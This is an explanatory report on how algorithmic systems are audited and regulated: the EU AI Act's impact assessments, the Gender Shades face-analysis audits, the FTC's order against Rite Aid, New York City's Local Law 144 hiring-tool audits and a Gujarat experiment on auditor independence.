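The European Union's AI Act will require some deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system, to do assessments of this kind. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, public bodies and private companies providing public services must do one for most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that help decide who receives public benefits, so a model like Smart Check would probably need one. Lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life or health cover must also do the assessment.

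Before first use, the deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what specific harms they face. It must also set out its plans for human oversight and for responding if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. It then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act's rules on AI systems. The deployer must update any information it thinks is out of date.

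The deployer can begin without the regulator's approval. The regulator can act against a dangerous or unlawful system under other parts of the Act, but the assessment can't block use. Unlike Canada's assessment, it doesn't produce a score that triggers extra safeguards. *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that deployers "could" involve affected groups and independent experts, so consultation is optional. Article 27 doesn't require a pilot either, so Amsterdam voluntarily did more than the EU will require.

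The assessment duty was due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. For systems already in use before the new start date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner. The amendment also lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which avoids duplicate work but may encourage them to copy old answers instead of examining risks such as discrimination afresh.

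## Gender Shades, an outside audit of face analysis products

In April and May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service run by the Chinese company Megvii. They had only the access any outside developer could get and no power to stop the products, whereas Amsterdam's officials had full access to their fraud model and could stop it. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported that all three products made most of their mistakes on women with darker skin. By the summer of 2018, all three companies had released more accurate versions.

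The software guessed whether the person in a photograph was male or female, a task called gender classification. This differs from face recognition, in which software tries to identify the person.

### How the audit worked

Developers usually test face software on a benchmark, a fixed set of photographs. Older benchmarks contained mostly lighter-skinned people. In IJB-A, a set released by the US government, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so a product could get many of them wrong and still score well.

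Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations towards either the light or the dark end of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale, and the researchers classed the three lighter types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". They inferred gender from names, titles and appearance. The table gives the share of each group that the products misclassified.

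| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the benchmark | 100% | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| Microsoft's errors | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++'s errors | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM's errors | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A single accuracy figure can hide such differences. Suppose someone had tested Microsoft's product on 1,000 faces with the same mix of people as IJB-A: 44 darker women, 160 darker men, 202 lighter women and 594 lighter men. At the error rates in the table, it would misclassify about 9 of the darker women (44 × 20.8%), 10 of the darker men, 3 of the lighter women and none of the lighter men. That is 22 mistakes in 1,000, or an accuracy of almost 98%, even though the product misclassifies about one in five darker women.

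Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality might explain the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of good quality and included people of both skin groups. All of Microsoft's mistakes there were on darker-skinned women. They did not conclude that skin colour alone caused the errors, because darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

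The audit was not completely independent of the companies. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared, and Microsoft's product had the lowest overall error rate. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, and the paper gave enough detail for others to rebuild the benchmark and check the findings.

### The retest in 2018

On 19 December 2017 the auditors sent their paper to the three companies with the company names removed, which gave them time to respond. The names became public in February 2018, first in a New York Times article and then at an academic conference. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and the small face recognition firm Kairos.

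| | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

IBM improved less for darker women than the other audited companies did, though it reported an error rate of only 3.5% for this group. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer. A company that tests its own product can choose methods that favour it, and outsiders may not notice unless they run the test themselves.

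### Did the audit cause the improvement?

In August 2018, Amazon's product performed about as badly on darker-skinned women as IBM's and Face++'s products had the year before. Amazon was comparable in size to IBM and Microsoft, so a general improvement in face analysis should have reached its product too. IBM and Microsoft also referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. Both facts suggest that the audit had an effect.

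The results for Amazon and Kairos don't prove that being named in the first audit made the other companies improve, because Raji and Buolamwini tested these two only once. Nobody knows how their products performed in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose the two companies at random. They picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit. Kairos knew about the problem and still had a high error rate, perhaps because it had fewer resources or because nobody had embarrassed it by name.

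General technical progress could still explain part of the change. IBM released its new version 66 days after the auditors sent their results, fast enough to suggest that some of the work was already under way. Microsoft and Face++ took about six months.

The effect of market pressure is harder to separate from that of the audit. The audit named three competitors together, which let customers compare them. Once IBM had updated its product, the other two companies had a commercial reason to do the same. Raji and Buolamwini think this competition was part of how the audit worked, but customers may also have wanted better products for reasons unrelated to the audit.

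The companies might also have optimised their products for this benchmark. The auditors had not given them the photographs, but the portraits were on parliaments' public websites, and IBM tested its new version on a replica of the benchmark. A product tuned to the benchmark could do well on politicians' portraits and still misclassify other darker-skinned women. A new test on different but equally balanced photographs would have shown whether this had happened.

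On balance, the audit probably made the three companies fix the problem sooner than they otherwise would have. How much sooner is unknown.

### From better software to limits on police sales

The companies mostly treated the problem the audit found as one of data. IBM assembled Diversity in Faces, a more varied collection of faces, from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr. Those people had never agreed to appear in a dataset for face recognition, so IBM invaded many people's privacy in trying to treat one group more fairly. Microsoft also set up an internal ethics committee in March 2018, and IBM published principles in May.

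Amazon shareholders cited the audit's results in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to the police. Amazon resisted the request at first. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited the results in letters to federal agencies. In June 2020, during mass protests over racism and policing in the United States, IBM gave up its face recognition business, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. The protests are a more likely cause of the timing than the audit, which was more than two years old, but the audit had given the companies' critics figures to quote.

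These promises were value statements, and each company could interpret or change its own. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. IBM agreed in 2023 to build a biometric system for the British government that includes face matching. Congress has still not passed a law that would meet Microsoft's condition. In September 2026 legislators revived a bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit permission from Congress to use biometric systems, according to *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026).

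Amazon's pause also applied only to police. Leaked documents indicate that an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 for analysis with Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition product, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. The documents do not establish that the software led to any particular arrest. Amazon's cloud division replied that it could not see what customers did with its services. In *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*, Saunders (2026) reports that a group of Amazon workers responded with petitions against such sales.

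### A more accurate product may still be the wrong one to use

The improvements that followed Gender Shades were in gender classification and did not carry over to face recognition in general. In 2019 the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms. When the software compared two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, it wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the algorithm. Such errors can put people in jail, and *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed two lawsuits in 2026 over wrongful arrests that followed incorrect matches.

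Better accuracy would reduce wrongful arrests, but some objections would remain. If police filmed a peaceful demonstration and correctly identified everyone there, the error rates would show no problem for any group. People might still stay away from the next demonstration, and a more accurate system would give them more reason to stay away.

An auditor who measures accuracy has no authority to decide whether such a system should be allowed. Legislators and companies have sometimes made that decision. San Francisco and several other American cities have restricted government use of face recognition, and in May 2026 Erie County in New York banned businesses from using it, after the supermarket chain Wegmans disclosed that it was doing so. Maung's (2026) *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition* describes the law as one of the most restrictive in the country. In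 2022 Microsoft began to withdraw its feature that guessed people's gender, although the feature was by then far more accurate than in 2017.

### The order against Rite Aid

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can go to court to stop a company from using a system. In December 2023 it reached a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

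According to the FTC, Rite Aid used the technology in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The system compared customers with tens of thousands of images, many of them blurred pictures from security cameras and employees' phones. It produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in mostly white areas. Staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or asked its suppliers whether they had.

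The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) also required Rite Aid to delete the photographs and any models derived from them. After the ban, the company could use such a system only if it first assessed the risks to customers in writing and tested the system under realistic conditions, including for differences by race, sex, age and disability. It would have to repeat both every year, and stop using the system if it could not promptly remove a substantial risk. The order thus made an impact assessment and an audit conditions of use that a court could enforce. Testing under realistic conditions matters because software that does well on clear parliamentary portraits may fail on a blurred picture of a shopper.

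But the order came too late to protect the customers in the complaint. VentureBeat reported that Rite Aid "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and said it had run only a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating. The ban could therefore prevent a return to face recognition, but it did not end the original use. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It was already bankrupt, and it closed its last shops in October 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rite Aid closes all of its stores nationwide* (2025), so nobody will find out whether the tests would have worked.

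Buolamwini and Gebru got companies to change their products within months, but could not restrict anyone's use of those products. The FTC, which had the power to restrict use, acted years after the harm.

### How typical is Gender Shades?

Birhane and colleagues surveyed audits and found that only some led to accountability. They name Gender Shades as one of the academic audits that did. They judged that journalists had achieved the most of any kind of auditor they compared. For instance, reporting by The Markup helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich patients in cities, and journalists' audits of how Facebook delivered advertisements helped prompt legal action. Civil society groups often succeeded through the courts. In Idaho, an algorithm had determined cuts to disabled people's benefits, and the ACLU won an injunction against them.

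Regulators' results depended on their powers. Britain's data protection regulator could fine TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data, while the American standards institute that tested the 189 algorithms can't penalise anyone. Firms working for the people harmed, such as Foxglove, achieved more than consultants working for a system's owner. HireVue had commissioned an audit from ORCAA, but it announced that it would stop analysing job candidates' faces only after a privacy group had complained to the FTC.

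Audits that had consequences tended to have a specific target and specific demands, reach the public, and involve the people affected or their advocates. It seemed to matter less whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company, or whether the audit came before or after launch. Gender Shades had several of the features linked to success, since it named three companies, identified the group they were failing, and reached the press. Most academic audits of products stop at measurement, and only 14% of their abstracts mention accountability.

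The survey can't establish that these features caused the results. Its evidence on journalism comes mainly from two prominent newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup, whereas its academic studies include many that few people outside the field read. A fair comparison would need an equally broad sample of journalists' investigations, including those that companies ignored. Birhane and colleagues also did not calculate what share of each kind of audit led to a change, so their work doesn't show how often an audit like Gender Shades succeeds.

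## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools

In 2021, the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The law tried to make testing routine for these tools, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru chose which face analysis products to test, and companies they left out faced no scrutiny. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. No other government had required bias audits of commercial algorithms before.

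### What the law requires

The law applies to tools that help decide whom to hire or promote for jobs in the city, including remote jobs that report to a city office. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, DCWP's rules limit this to employers that do one of three things:

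- rely on the tool's output alone;
- give the output more weight than any other criterion;
- use the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision.

Suppose a shop's software scores each applicant out of 100. The law applies if the manager interviews only the 20 highest scorers, but not if the manager gives equal weight to the score and to work experience.

An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year to compare the tool's results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and give candidates 10 days' notice that it will use the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because the candidate has a disability. The auditor can't have a financial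 stake in the employer or the tool, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so this is a second-party audit.

These duties fall on employers, although most rent their tools from vendors. The city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere.

Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations, and each day can count as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500). The true maximum is unclear because the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting.

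The law sets no score that a tool must reach. An employer can publish an audit that shows a large gap between groups and keep using the tool. Doing so may break other laws against discrimination, which the city's Commission on Human Rights and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforce. The law's supporters hoped that publicity would be enough, because applicants would avoid employers with biased tools and employers would then want fairer tools.

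### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances to the next stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants advance. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the men's impact ratio is 1 (0.5 ÷ 0.5) and the women's is 0.8 (0.4 ÷ 0.5).

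Under the four-fifths rule, which dates from federal guidelines of 1978, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it. The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.8, which would fall to 0.78 if one fewer had advanced. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, since an employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and a practice with a higher one can still be unlawful.

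Many tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of everyone in the data. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, it selects 4% of the women and 16% of the men. The ratio of those selection rates is 0.25, but the required audit would not reveal it.

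### How missing data can reverse the result

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. An auditor must report how many there are but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could matter. If *n* women applied, *s* of them advanced, and *x* more applicants are of unknown sex, the women's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

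The table adds 50 applicants of unknown sex to the earlier example and keeps the men's selection rate at 50%. The lower bound applies if all 50 are women whom the tool rejected, and the upper bound applies if all 50 are women whom it advanced.

| Assumption about the 50 applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the required audit | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | 0.80 |
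| All women, none advanced | 40 ÷ 150 = 27% | 0.53 |
| All women, all advanced | 90 ÷ 150 = 60% | 1.20 |
| Half women, none of whom advanced | 40 ÷ 125 = 32% | 0.64 |
| Half women, all of whom advanced | 65 ÷ 125 = 52% | 1.04 |

The published ratio of 0.8 just meets the four-fifths rule, but the tool might be rejecting women far more often than men, or favouring them. Although the extreme cases are unlikely, the range is wide even if only half of the 50 are women.

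In the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. The figure falls to 28% if these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, although Gerchick and colleagues doubt that they did. Many of the audits therefore can't rule out discrimination, though these figures don't show that the tools discriminate.

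Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants advanced, though the law doesn't require this. If 20 of the 50 did, the women's selection rate would be between 31% (40 ÷ 130) and 50% (60 ÷ 120), instead of between 27% and 60%.

### What 116 published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, who include staff of the ACLU, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so they searched the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job.

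Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. The audits therefore revealed possible problems that the public could not have seen before.

An earlier result looks more favourable to the tools. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in 13 reports collected by Wright and colleagues were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each report contains many ratios, and the other 4% is about 15 ratios, an average of more than one per report. Some low ratios are probably due to chance, since a few applicants can greatly change a small group's selection rate.

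Missing data was the most common weakness. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. For the smallest groups, such as Native Hawaiians, even a little missing data meant the true ratio could be almost anything.

The data auditors did have was sometimes of little use. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data, which the law allows if there are too few real records. In at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores could not show how the tool treats people.

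Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from HireVue, and some of the results were identical, probably because they came from the same analysis. If Pfizer set a stricter cut-off than JetBlue, for example, a shared audit might not show the effect on Pfizer's applicants.

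Some auditors and vendors still drew confident conclusions. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

### Why silence doesn't prove a breach

Wright and colleagues studied how many employers complied. About five months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says that the students spent at most 30 minutes on each employer, and that the researchers then checked the findings and asked employers to correct any errors. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 267 of the employers had open jobs under the city's jurisdiction, and those employers accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

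The other 95% or so did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may use them in ways the law doesn't cover. Two employers could rent the same software and get the same scores, but only one would need an audit if only that one gave the score more weight than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how its recruiters make their decisions. An employer may also have sent its notices by email, or posted its audit where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether an employer without a published audit has broken the law.

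Employers also have a reason not to publish audit results. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost much more than the city's fines. Some employers may therefore have commissioned an audit and withheld a bad result. If so, the 116 published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) trace the law's narrow scope partly to lobbying. They read the 46 comments DCWP received on the final version of its rules. Vendors and hiring platforms thought the law was too broad. Civil society groups wanted to remove the words "substantially assist" because employers could use them to exempt themselves, but the words stayed. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted also said vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Some of the researchers weren't neutral, since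 they had submitted comments themselves.

### What auditors said about their work

Groves and colleagues also interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. Getting data was one of the main difficulties. The law requires employers to arrange audits, but vendors often hold the records, and some refused to share them or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get the data.

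The rules also left room for manipulation. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick records "that would give stellar results". Another client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, based on their rough share of the national population. Auditors often guessed race or sex from applicants' names, although the rules forbid it. In some early cases the employer did the audit in-house, arguing that a different department was independent enough.

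The interviewees disagreed about whether an independent auditor may advise clients on how to fix the problems it finds. Some gave such advice, while others thought that an auditor should only assess. Financial auditors in the United States face strict limits on selling other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no such rule.

Some interviewees thought the law had helped. One said it had got clients thinking about responsible AI, and that the resulting documents gave ordinary staff a basis for commenting on how their company used AI. Another reported that clients who had been reluctant to share data gave full access once the first results suggested a problem. These interviewees sell audits and related advice, so they have an interest in describing them as useful. The group was also small, and some were still working out how to apply the law, so the interviews can't establish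 how common these practices were.

### The state's audit of the enforcing agency

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review concluding that DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but it received only two about hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's telephone line for information and complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the staff's calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. In one case, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were obeying the law, especially since rejected applicants may not know that an automated tool assessed them.

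DCWP checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They wrote it for DCI Consulting, which carries out audits under the law and so could gain from stricter enforcement.

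DCWP had mostly not followed its own investigation procedures or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. Neither review of the 32 companies could detect an employer that had unlawfully published no audit, because researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had identified these companies from their published audits.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff later concluded that DCWP could investigate without waiting for complaints, but rarely did.

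DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. For example, it agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the cases the Comptroller's staff had identified. DCWP's claim about non-compliance is hard to accept because it had collected little evidence that could have contradicted it.

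### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP's enforcement became more aggressive after Zohran Mamdani took office as mayor in January 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, had led the FTC's consumer protection bureau under President Biden. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early actions over delivery workers' pay and illegal fees at employment agencies, but none under Local Law 144. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reviewed the law and the Comptroller's findings without mentioning any fine or amendment.

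Enforcement may increase. In October Levine outlined a strategy for regulating AI that emphasised existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

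City legislators have also responded. A bill introduced in May would create an office to handle complaints about unlawful uses of AI, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees. Neither measure would require employers to stop using a tool that performs poorly in an audit.

### What stronger enforcement could not fix

Better enforcement could correct some of the failures under the existing law. DCWP could reject in-house audits, act on the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff found, and fine employers that let their audits lapse. It could also demand evidence from employers that claim an exemption.

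The scope of the law is a harder problem. An investigator might find that an employer gives a tool's score the same weight as work experience and so needs no audit, even if the score decides many applications. Nobody knows how many audits are missing because employers are lawfully exempt and how many because employers are evading the law. The city would have to change the definition to bring more tools under the law.

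Even if every employer complied, an honest auditor could follow the rules and still miss discrimination. The rules permit pooled data, require auditors to use the median score as the cut-off (though employers may use a different one), and let auditors leave applicants of unknown sex or race out of the ratios. The published audits are probably weak more because of these rules than because of poor enforcement, although stricter checks might have caught the worst test data.

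The law's most important limit is that it does not require employers to act on audit results. A company can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, and broader scope, better data and stricter enforcement would not change that. The law gives nobody new authority to stop a tool because it is biased. DCWP can penalise an employer for using a tool without an audit, but the employer can then comply by commissioning one.

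This outcome resembles the symbolic compliance Edelman described, but it is a poor test of Ayres and Braithwaite's theory because employers had little reason to expect a penalty in the law's first two years.

Two states have since taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, but it doesn't require a yearly audit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify applicants and employees about automated tools. It also lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. That gives employers a reason to test their tools, but judges would need to look closely at the quality of the tests. If they gave employers credit just for having done some testing, they would repeat the pattern that Edelman found in earlier employment cases.

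### Whether any employer changed its tool

No named employer is known to have changed or dropped a hiring tool because of a Local Law 144 audit. Such changes may have happened privately, and the published audits make them hard to detect. Gerchick and colleagues found successors in 2024 to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. The reports often lacked version numbers, so when a ratio improved, readers couldn't tell whether the vendor had changed the tool or the auditor had used different data.

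Some employers seem to have given up AI hiring tools to avoid the audit. In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), Michael Schulman, a lawyer who advises employers, said people had told him they were giving up AI tools they had used before. This is second-hand evidence about unnamed companies, and it doesn't suggest they had found their tools biased. Two other companies removed audits they had posted, but that doesn't show they stopped using the tools.

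Applicants may not have benefited when employers gave up these tools. Some of Schulman's clients had hoped AI would help them notice candidates they would otherwise have overlooked, and worried that their applicant pools would become less diverse without it. In fields such as private equity and investment banking, employers have often recruited through alumni associations and word of mouth, methods that Local Law 144 doesn't require them to audit.

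## An experiment in Gujarat on who chooses and pays the auditor

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers choose and pay the auditors who test their hiring tools. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a study of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers randomly selected some plants, which could no longer choose or pay their own auditors, and then checked the audits against independent measurements. Writers on AI audits rely on the result, and *Outsider Oversight*, for example, cites it in arguing that companies should not select or directly pay their auditors.

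### The old system and the reform

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the air and wastewater. An auditor who filed false reports could lose certification. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

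Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010 they placed 233 of the plants, chosen at random, under a reformed system with four elements:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
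- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

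### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported only 7% of readings for particulate matter (soot and dust from boiler chimneys) above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers', which suggests that many auditors had made their numbers up.

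Across all pollutants, 56% of the engineers' readings were within the limits, but the auditors had reported that about 85% were. The old system therefore produced about 29 false reports of compliance for every 100 readings. The reform cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5 in 100.

Advance notice of audits doesn't explain most of the gap. Plants under both systems knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, yet most of the gap disappeared under the reformed system. Better auditors don't explain the improvement either, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them.

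About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For organic waste in water, at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams. The average reading was 191 and the limit was 30, so a plant at the average would still have been far above the limit after such a fall. Overall, the share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

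Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings under the old system also enlarged the estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped those readings. The dirtiest plants were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases when an inspection found a plant only slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was over ten times the limit. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, because accurate audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them.

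The reform did not get more plants to submit audits. Roughly 30% of plants filed no report in a given year under either system. Some may not have been required to, but there are signs that some especially dirty plants did not file under the old system.

### Why nobody knows which element mattered most

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the package's elements. Testing each element would have required a separate group, and there were too few plants. The elements also depend on one another. If a central pool had paid the auditors but plants had still picked them, lenient auditors would have kept getting more work. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but left the fee at 24,000 rupees, many auditors could not have afforded to take the readings. Without rechecks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept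 inventing numbers.

There is some evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped. Reported pollution under the reformed system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the bonus was not randomly assigned, so something else that changed then could have contributed.

*Outsider Oversight* says the trial showed that audits were more accurate when a common pool paid the auditors. This attributes the combined effect of the trial's four changes to just one of them. A law that changed only who pays AI auditors would rely on a change that the trial did not test on its own.

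The state adopted the new system permanently in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the experimenters' own research network, J-PAL, describes software that assigns auditors at random so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. According to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the experiment, the new rules also included a fixed fee and rechecks, and India's national clean air programme encourages other states to copy them.

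India's Comptroller and Auditor General later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and criticized them. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, records that the audits were not public and that some of their data did not match the regulator's own inspections. Only six of the 26 estimated a plant's total air emissions, and five of those miscalculated it. The chapter does not compare these audits with earlier ones, so it can't show whether the reform improved them. It does suggest that independent auditors can still do poor work if the regulator doesn't follow up, and the state had abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018.

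### The experiment on inspections

The same researchers ran another experiment alongside the first, on the regulator's own inspections. It covered 960 plants. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 481 of them were eligible for extra inspections, which the researchers allocated at random. Inspections at these plants more than doubled, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that compliance rose only slightly.

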